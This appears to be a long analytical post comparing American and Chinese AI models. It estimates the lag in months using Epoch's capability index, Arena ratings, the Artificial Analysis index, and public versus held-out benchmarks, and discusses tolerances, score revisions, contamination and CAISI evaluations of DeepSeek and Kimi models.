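On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3. OpenAI's o3, with 146.8, was the first American model to exceed that score by more than the one-point tolerance. The lag is therefore measured from o3's release on 16 April, which makes it 7.5 months. The table shows the lag under other tolerances, using the same published scores. Epoch did not publish these calculations, and its own figure for the day may differ slightly.

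| Tolerance | First American model still ahead | Its score | Its release | Lag on 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | o3 | 146.8 | 16 April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| 1 point | o3 | 146.8 | 16 April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| 2 points | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 9 July 2025 | 4.8 months |
| 3 points | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | 3.8 months |

Raising the tolerance from one point to two shortens the lag by almost three months, although a point normally represents less than one month of progress. This is because xAI's Grok 4 came out 12 weeks after o3 and scored less than a point higher. When the frontier barely moves for months, a small change in the definition of a match can change the measured lag by that whole period.

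The difference between o3 and Qwen3-Max is also small in test results, at about eight percentage points on ARC-AGI and three on WeirdML, going by the slopes given earlier. A tester could easily move a score by three percentage points by changing the prompt or giving the model more time to reason.

Neither tolerance is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's intervals were 144.5 to 148.8 for o3, 145.1 to 149.4 for Grok 4, and a much wider 139.8 to 153.2 for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max would have been nearly a year behind at the bottom of its range, and level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model that day, at the top.

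Other Chinese models give a narrower range. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, for example, scored 145.26, almost the same as Qwen3-Max, but its interval was only 141.9 to 148.4. The lag is about eight months at the low end of that interval and about four at the high end. This range probably still overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because two models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors. But the data could not distinguish a lag of five months from one of seven and a half, and which of the two resulted depended on the choice of a one-point tolerance.

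### The past scores change too

Epoch estimates all the models' scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others, including models released years earlier. In December 2025 Epoch reported that no Chinese model had yet matched o3, but the scores it published in May and September 2026 show that at least one had already done so by then.

| Scores as of | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | First Chinese model within one point of o3 | Lag |
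|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 146.8 | 144.6 | 145.1 | None | More than 8 months |
| May 2026 | 147.3 | 146.5 | 145.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 7.5 months |
| September 2026 | 147.1 | 146.5 | 146.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

None of these models changed between December and September. DeepSeek-V3.2 was new when Epoch first scored it, and its score rose by almost two points in later fits. Recent models tend to have few results, so their first scores are the least reliable, and the current lag depends on those scores. The answer is steadier without any tolerance, since in both 2026 versions the first Chinese model to score higher than o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3.

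Some of the revisions lengthen China's lag. DeepSeek-V2, which Epoch originally counted as the first match for GPT-4, is 1.6 points below it in the September 2026 scores. The first match is now Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month later, so the lag grows from 14 months to almost 15.

Epoch calculated its seven-month average before these revisions. Applying the five steps as written to the September 2026 scores gives an average lag of 6.0 months from September 2023 to the end of 2025. This average covers two very different periods, and the same scores can be used to extend the calculation into 2026.

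| Period | Average lag |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 to 6 June 2024 | 10.3 months |
| 7 June 2024 to 31 December 2025 | 3.9 months |
| 1 January to 31 August 2026 | 6.0 months |

Throughout the first period, Chinese developers had yet to match GPT-4, so the lag is measured from March 2023. Those nine months make up a third of the days up to the end of 2025 but more than half of the total lag. Averaging over days gives a long wait extra weight because it adds both more days and higher daily values. Six or seven months is therefore a fair average for 2023 to 2025, but on most days the lag was either much longer or somewhat shorter.

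The 3.9-month average for the middle period also depends on Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, which counts as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than a tenth of a point. If it had scored a tenth of a point lower, the average would be 4.3 months, and the contrast with the first period would remain.

### Why open models seem closer to the frontier

Epoch has also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, publishing a figure of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Both are well below the seven-month average for Chinese models, although Chinese developers made most of the leading open-weight models. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch calculated the figures.

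The October 2025 estimate, which was 3.5 months and which Epoch AI rounded down, is an average over the scores that open models had already reached. The highest-scoring open model in the October data was DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, at 139.6. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored higher, so the average excluded the lag in matching them. The national calculation averages over days instead, so it counted every day that o3 went unmatched by a Chinese model.

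Epoch also used a looser standard for a match, counting an open model as caught up if its score was not statistically significantly lower than the closed model's. Because the uncertainty intervals were several points wide, an open model could trail by more than the one point allowed in the national calculation and still count as a match. Including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open model, shortened the average further.

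Llama no longer affected the comparison by 2026, because the leading open models from January to May came from Moonshot and Z.ai. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) still reported a shorter lag than the seven months for China. This time Epoch AI averaged over days, as in the national calculation, and the main difference was the test for whether one model had matched another.

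That test uses bootstrapping, in which a computer draws a random sample from all the benchmark scores, allowing repeats, and fits the whole index again. Doing this many times shows how much each model's index score depends on which benchmark results were available. An open model needed to win in only 5% of the samples to count as having caught up.

A model can pass this test even if it is probably worse than the model it is compared with. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of two points, the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples as long as its central score is no more than 3.3 points lower. At the recent pace of the American frontier, 3.3 points is almost three months of progress.

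Epoch's stricter rule, which requires a higher central score, gave an average of six months. The national rule, which allows a one-point tolerance, gives 6.2 months when applied to the September 2026 scores for the same dates. The Chinese lag and the open-model lag for early 2026 are therefore about the same when a match is defined similarly.

Unlike the national rule, the 5% rule measures how long ago closed models became clearly better than the best open model of the day. That is reasonable when data are noisy, but noisier data also make it easier for a follower to meet the rule, so the measured lag shrinks as the evidence gets worse. The six-month figure is better for estimating when the follower most likely caught up. Epoch thinks four months may be too short, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

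### Kimi K3 on the index

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Epoch had no score for it. scaling01 first predicted one from the Artificial Analysis index, which runs from 0 to 100. Progress on a bounded scale looks slower near the top, so he stretched the index's scores to remove the ceiling before comparing them with the ECI. This gave Kimi K3 an estimated ECI score of 158.3.

The first real test results were less favourable, with Kimi K3 scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. scaling01 combined Epoch's early results with Moonshot's own and fitted a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. He used this score to estimate lags of 4.4 to 5.3 months from the neighbouring models and 6.1 months from the trend lines.

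In Epoch's own September 2026 data, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. This is almost two points higher than scaling01's estimate, but the neighbouring American models' scores had also risen. Kimi K3 still falls between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag is still in the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch's trend line for the American frontier passes 157.3 in about the second week of February 2026, which makes the lag 5.1 months.

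The lag here also depends on the tolerance. Under Epoch's one-point rule, it is measured from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro and is 4.4 months. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 1.2 points above Kimi K3, so with a two-point tolerance the lag would be measured from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and would be 2.8 months.

Forecasts of the lag are longer than the seven-month average. Besides forecasting that China as a whole would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, scaling01 extended the trend lines of single developers. On those trends, Moonshot would match it on 23 December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months, and Z.ai on 31 December, a lag of 8.8 months. The national forecast is longer because the trend line for China as a whole rises more slowly than either company's.

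The two company forecasts are probably optimistic, because Moonshot and Z.ai were the fastest-improving Chinese developers of the previous year and some of that speed may have been luck that won't continue. The ranges are also wide, at 7 to 10.6 months for Moonshot and 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai. Even the shortest of these lags is longer than the backward-looking estimate of five months. On these trends, Chinese developers would take longer to match Mythos Preview than they had taken to reach the level of Kimi K3.

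## Leaderboards and percentage gaps

In April 2026 news outlets reported that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. This was a gap in scores on Arena, a website where members of the public vote on models' answers. The percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point that Arena's operators chose for their scale. Converted into time, the same ratings put China about five months behind, which is close to the estimates from Epoch's index.

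### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor picks the better answer, or votes that they tie or that both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a model's reputation can't influence the result because voting is blind. The site also chooses which two models appear, so fans can't keep choosing their favourite.

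Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site's operators deal with this. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model one rating, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the chess-style scale that Arena publishes, the formula is

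chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes together. Two models can be rated against each other even if voters never compared them directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The curve that converts rating gaps into chances of winning has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with a rival model in place of a benchmark.

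### Stanford's figures

The best-known comparisons of American and Chinese Arena ratings appear in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives the American lead as 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* gives the same two gaps in rating points. The *AI Index Report 2026* compares the March 2026 ratings of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464), a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The win rates in the table come from the formula above.

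| Date | Score gap | As a percentage | Chance that the American model wins a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 103 points | 9.26% | 64% |
| February 2025 | 23 points | 1.70% | 53% |
| March 2026 | 39 points | 2.7% | 56% |

Of these figures, only the win rate has a direct meaning. In March 2026, voters comparing the two countries' best models would have preferred the American answer about 56 times in 100, counting ties as half a win for each side. The gap was much wider in May 2023. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 then had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A lead of more than 300 points means winning at least 85% of votes. That comparison was lopsided, though, because the Chinese model on Stanford's chart at that point is ChatGLM-6B, a small model of about six billion parameters.

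### Why 2.7% is not a distance

The AI Index gets 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary, as Chiang and colleagues note, and so is the ECI's.

If Arena's operators subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the two models would be rated 503 and 464. The American model would still win 56% of votes, but its percentage lead would be 8.4%. If they added 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 1.6%.

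The percentage gap also tends to shrink as models improve, even if the gap in points stays the same. In January 2024, the gap was 103 points, or 9.26% of the Chinese model's rating of about 1,112. If the Chinese rating were 1,464, the same gap would be 7.0%, but the American model would still have a 64% chance of winning.

This percentage is easily confused with a difference in test scores. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a gap in Arena ratings, but the earlier figures are differences in the share of benchmark questions that models answered correctly, so the two can't be meaningfully compared. Stanford also measured the earlier figures at the end of 2023, not in May.

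### What the votes reward

People vote on Arena for the answer they prefer, and they can prefer it for reasons other than correctness. Stanford HAI lists the order, length and style of the answers among the possible sources of bias in the votes. A long, neatly formatted answer may beat a short, correct one, especially when the voter doesn't know the subject. Arena therefore also publishes ratings with "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting.

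The questions are also mostly short. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues analysed, which ran to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and questions averaged 95 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two models that handle such questions well will split the votes fairly evenly, even if one is much better at a research problem or a day-long programming task. Arena can therefore make models look closer in ability than they are on harder work.

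The most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), studied two million contests and found that Arena's operators let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena.

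Researchers demonstrated the effect by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model got 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point difference is almost as large as the American lead in March 2026, although all four ratings had margins of error of roughly 20 to 30 points.

Luck alone can therefore raise a company's best score. If each rating has a standard error of 11 points, as the margins for the identical copies suggest, the best of ten identical copies will score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. This advantage should fade as a model collects more votes after its release, but an advantage that comes from suiting Arena's voters better will last. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but their figures for the gain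 are inconsistent, at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

Companies that take part can also collect the questions visitors ask their models, and learn from them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

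A year earlier, Arena's operators, Chiang and colleagues, had reported that the public's votes agreed well with those of experts, and that visitors' questions were varied and hard enough to tell models apart. These findings answer the worry that voters are careless, but not the concern about private testing. In December 2024, after Cohere's researchers had complained, the operators promised in a published policy to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues still found large differences in early 2025, when the most-shown OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests and the most-shown model from the start-up Reka in 3.3%.

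Private testing probably made China look further behind than it was in early 2025, because the companies that Singh and colleagues name as its main beneficiaries (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon) are all American. Short questions, by contrast, probably made China look closer than it was.

### The claim that the gap has "effectively closed"

The 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". This is a fair description for ordinary chat. Voters would have preferred ByteDance's answer about 44% of the time, and many people using both models for everyday questions would struggle to say which was better.

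But the report's own figures show that the gap grew over the previous year. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI switched to ratings with style control on and revised its February 2025 figures to 1,405 for OpenAI's o1 and 1,400 for DeepSeek-R1. The 2025 edition had Google in the lead with 1,385 and DeepSeek at 1,362. The familiar series of 103, 23 and 39 points therefore mixes two scales. On the newer scale, the American lead grew from five points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Some of that growth could be noise, since five points is well within the usual margin of error.

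The report also describes two similar gaps in opposite ways. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one, Z.ai's GLM-5, by 49 points, a gap the report says had "reopened". A 49-point lead means winning 57% of votes, compared with 56% for the US lead over Chinese models that had "effectively closed". The wording differs because open models had been only seven points behind in August 2024, while Chinese models had been hundreds of points behind in 2023.

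The gap in Stanford's ratings can be converted to months using the leader's rate of improvement. The top American rating rose by 98 points in the 13 months from February 2025 to March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is just over five months. This estimate is rough, because the top rating rises in steps and an error of a few points would change the result by weeks. Still, the Arena estimate is close to the six-month average lag on Epoch's ECI for January to August 2026, and both measures still show a gap.

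A five-month lag can be hard to see on Arena because many of the top models have similar ratings. In early 2026 the 15 highest-rated models were within about 46 points of each other, and the only Chinese model among them was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

### Tests that run out of room

The AI Index also compares the two countries on ordinary benchmarks, measuring each gap as the difference between the percentages of questions their best models got right. According to Stanford HAI, these gaps shrank dramatically in one year.

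| Benchmark | Content | Gap at end of 2023 | Gap at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions that include images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH | Competition maths problems | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

Unlike Arena ratings, these scores have a real zero, for a model that gets nothing right. They also have a ceiling of 100%, so the gap between two models must shrink as both approach it. Suppose one model has a 73% chance of answering a typical question correctly and a weaker one has a 50% chance, a gap of 23 points. If each model's ability, as measured in item response theory, rises by the same amount, they might reach 98% and 95%. The gap would then be only three points, even though the weaker model had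 not caught up.

Harder versions of the same tests show that this happens in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU, according to Stanford HAI, but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions and ten possible answers for each. By early 2026, MMLU-Pro was also too easy. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 89.3% on it, while GPT-5.2, which came out a year later and is much stronger on most other tests, scored 87.4%.

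A test can also be too hard to show a large gap. The best model scored 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam in the 2025 report, so no country could have trailed by more than 8.8 percentage points.

The ceiling does not account for all of the narrowing in 2024, because Chinese developers did catch up that year, as the matches with GPT-4 and GPT-4o show. But the gap fell by only 40% on MMMU, where scores were still well below the maximum, compared with 88% or more on the other three tests. MMMU's use of images may also have played a part, since DeepSeek's leading models at the time handled only text.

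MMMU scores also give an estimate of the lag. The best American score rose by 18.8 points during 2024, from 59.4% to 78.2%, so the remaining gap of 8.1 points equalled about five months of American progress. The gap on MMLU at the same date was 0.3 points, which would suggest that China was level. The five-month estimate is more believable, because a handful of badly written questions could decide which country leads on MMLU.

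### The Artificial Analysis index

The smallest lags come from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests on a scale from 0 to 100. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind the American models with the closest scores, and 2.9 months behind when it compared trend lines.

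The index's weights explain part of its difference from the ECI. By scaling01's count, 58% of the index comes from multi-step agent tasks and short programming problems, which were K3's strengths. If a Chinese and an American model tie on those tests and the American model leads by ten points on everything else, the index shows a gap of only 4.2 points. K3's weak FrontierMath results, which lowered its ECI score, matter much less in this index.

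Unlike the ECI, the index does not account for how hard each test is. scaling01 also suspects that developers can easily train for the kinds of task it contains. He still thinks its rankings match users' experience, and he treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That seems right. A company choosing a programming assistant may care more about this index, while a government asking which country could first automate mathematical research should probably care more about the ECI.

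The 1.5-month figure also depends heavily on release dates. K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and 49 days after it launched Claude Opus 4.8, which gives the range of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, which scaling01 rates slightly above Fable 5 on the ECI, gives 3.3 months.

The index has not always shown shorter lags for Chinese models than other measures do. In yaroslavvb's calculations, the longest lag for an open model was 9.8 months, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. On Epoch's scores, the same model was only 3.5 months behind. The shortest lag yaroslavvb found was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, although CAISI put that model about eight months behind on a different set of tests. The Artificial Analysis index therefore shows far more catching up between 2024 and 2026 than the other measures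 do. One likely reason is that Chinese developers became much better at agent tasks, which now make up a large part of the index.

A ceiling on scores could also produce this pattern, because American models started higher and had less room to improve. But after scaling01 corrected for the ceiling, Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, still had faster peak rates of progress than the American companies.

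Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both scored 53. The original K3 had scored 57 and Fable 5 had scored 60, so Artificial Analysis had evidently made the index harder since then. Scores from July therefore cannot be compared with scores from October, and lags can be compared only if each is calculated within one version of the index.

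Moonshot probably didn't fall further behind between K3 and K3.1 Pro, even though Raschka's figure of 93 days for K3.1 Pro is about twice the 1.5 months for K3. He appears to count up to 3 December, the day he published, rather than to each model's release. His 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, for example, go back from that date to 9 June, when Fable 5 launched. For K3.1 Pro, 93 days go back to 1 September, which is 52 days before its launch on 23 October. That gap of 1.7 months is almost the same as K3's.

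Forecasts based on the index have been much less reliable than the lags themselves. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the index in late 2027, while his trend lines for the ECI never cross. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag between open and closed models on the index and extended it to zero, which it reached on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

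## Tests whose questions developers could not see

DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models when it came out in April 2026, according to DeepSeek's own results, and eight months behind according to CAISI. CAISI's tests included two whose questions DeepSeek should not have been able to train on. Other testers who keep their questions secret have also found longer lags than public benchmarks show. Memorised answers may explain some of the difference, but secret tests also tend to be harder and to involve different work, and those factors probably mattered more for V4 Pro.

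### How a public test can flatter a model

A language model learns from text from much of the internet, which can include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers instead of working them out. A developer can also train towards a test without using its questions, by writing similar exercises or tuning the model to the test's answer format. This may teach the model useful skills, but its score on the test rises more than its ability at other work.

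A held-out test is a benchmark whose questions are not public. Keeping them private prevents most contamination but protects less well against training towards the test. A developer who knows that a secret test involves rewriting programs in another language can train a model on that task using other programs.

Even modest contamination can change a measured lag by months. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 100-question test unaided. If it has also memorised the answers to 20 questions, chosen at random, it will score 20 plus 60% of the other 80, or 68. If the best American score on that test rises by two points a month, the extra eight points make the model look four months closer to the frontier than it is.

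American developers train on the same internet, so contamination shortens the measured lag only if it raises Chinese scores more than American ones. One reason it might is that a Chinese model that matches an American model half a year later may have trained on benchmark questions, and discussions of the answers, that were published after the American model was trained.

Models from both countries show signs of contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) audited three American and three Chinese models using 513 questions from MMLU, the test of academic subjects. Reddy found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated and estimated that this raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, depending on the subject.

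Chinese developers also differ greatly in how much test material their models can reproduce. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet trained to act as assistants. Each model was allowed to keep writing after it answered a benchmark question, and some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the search company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with the official solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

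The researchers then re-marked each model's results on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. Baidu's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction can overstate the effect of memorisation, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. DeepSeek's contamination therefore looks too small to make an eight-month lag appear to be two months. However, the researchers tested the smaller Flash model, not V4 Pro, and the experiment covered only the main stage of training.

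Test content can also enter training data later. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned marking rules that were in the hidden checks but not in its instructions. The original K3 did this on one task. K3.1 Pro also scored 83.8% on a set of familiar programming tasks but 68.0% after small changes to them. Neither result shows that Chinese models are more contaminated than American ones, because the paper did not run the same tests on the leading American models.

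The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, allows a more direct comparison because its questions change every year. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024, but one comparison of AI models found that seven Chinese models scored an average of 13.7 percentage points lower in 2025, while 12 Western models scored 4.5 points lower. This would be consistent with the Chinese models having benefited more from seeing the 2024 questions or similar ones. However, the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrank or almost vanished in two other testers' data. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B lost only two points, the same as OpenAI's o3.

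Developers who train heavily on public benchmarks may also do better on secret ones. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French language models, describes an experiment in which the developers deliberately fed benchmark questions to a model late in training, making them up to 75% of the text at that stage. The model's scores rose to about the level of the leading models they compared it with, but not far beyond. Its scores also rose on some tests they had left out of the training, by up to 17 points on the healthcare test CareQA.

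### Seventeen benchmarks, public and held-out

The broadest comparison of the two kinds of test is a 2026 analysis of nine public and eight held-out benchmarks. In it, open-weight models trailed closed models by about four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the held-out ones. The gap on public tests is close to Epoch AI's estimates of four and six months for early 2026.

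The analysts divided each benchmark's scale into levels, usually five percentage points apart. For each level, they counted the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to reach several levels that DeepSeek-R1 reached 4.3 months later. If the same pair of models accounted for several levels on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair once. This gave about 110 delays, each dated to the open model's release. The delays are therefore backward-looking and exclude levels that no open model has reached.

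The main difficulty was that few benchmarks have scores for every important model. If an untested model would probably have reached a level much earlier, the analysts left that level out. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 make these decisions and overruled it in some cases, always to include a result it had rejected. Others might have chosen differently, but the analysts published the data and their reasons for each decision.

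On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The two kinds of test share no benchmarks, so one badly designed test is unlikely to explain the trend. When the analysts included only Chinese open models, the results were almost the same from July 2024 on. Before then, the Chinese lag was notably longer than the lag for all open models, because Meta's Llama models had kept open models closer to the frontier.

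The difference of about four months between public and held-out tests does not reliably measure contamination, because all three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests were held-out, and that group had the longest lag. Chinese models could be further behind at reasoning or do worse without familiar questions, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

Several other problems probably make the lag on held-out tests look too long:

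- **Hosting.** To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies that promise not to store data. Some of those companies run the models with faults that lower their scores.
- **Exposure of "private" questions.** OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers send ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services. Either could help American models reach a level earlier than they otherwise would.
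- **Luck.** Closed models have had more chances of a lucky score, because testers evaluate more of them.

The analysts suspect that the lag in real work is longer than eight to ten months. They reason that developers train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, even when the questions are secret, and that large American companies get more feedback from paying customers. This is plausible but speculative.

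DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on Epoch's index within months. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that on WeirdML, a held-out test of machine-learning tasks, no open model had caught up with the o1 models after 11 months. The models still behind included DeepSeek's updated R1 and newer models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

### The first official evaluations

The US government published its first detailed comparison on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, of which V3.1 was the best, against GPT-5, two smaller OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other government agencies. The report covered security, censorship and cost as well as capability, and gave the capability gap in scores rather than months.

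In December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release in November. The table gives some scores for both Chinese models, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
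| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| CVE-Bench (computer security) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the September report that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was fair for computer security, where GPT-5 led DeepSeek's V3.1 by 33 points on Cybench. On MMLU-Pro, the best American model led by about one point, but that test was by then too easy to show differences between strong models.

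By a rough estimate, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the United States frontier by less than three months on SMT and by more than five months on the three software and security tests. On SMT, it scored higher than GPT-5, which was then three months old. On all three software and security tests, it scored lower than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, more than five months earlier. Secrecy doesn't explain the difference, because these software and security tests were public.

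### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, this time used nine benchmarks in five areas and estimated the lag in months. Two of the benchmarks were held out. PortBench, which CAISI built, has a model rewrite a program in another programming language and measures how well the new version works. The other was a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Its owners call the set semi-private because a few outsiders may have seen it.

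| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
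| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |

DeepSeek's own report used a different selection of benchmarks, on which V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released about two months earlier. This could be because the report left out the three tests in the table on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 the most, by 14 to 17 points. Of the other six tests, V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four and trailed it by five points or less on two.

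Scores on the maths tests were close to the maximum, which makes V4 Pro look closer to GPT-5.5 than it was. V4 Pro scored only three points lower on SMT but made at least three times as many mistakes.

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro on CAISI's combined scale means that its odds of solving a task are about 12 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance, and if V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 58%. Given the margins of error in both scores, the factor could be between about 10 and 16.

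The ratio is smaller on individual tests. Success rates of 78% and 44% on PortBench correspond to odds that differ by a factor of about 4.5. Averaging over easy and hard tasks hides some of the difference between two models, because both solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest.

V4 Pro fell from 74% on the public SWE-Bench to 44% on the secret PortBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell about as far, from 73% to 41%. If memorised answers had accounted for much of V4 Pro's public score, it should have fallen further than an American model of similar ability, unless that model had memorised just as much. A better explanation than contamination is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply. The security test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, was public and still showed a gap of 39 points. DeepSeek's choice of tests therefore probably did more than contamination to make an eight-month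 lag look like two months.

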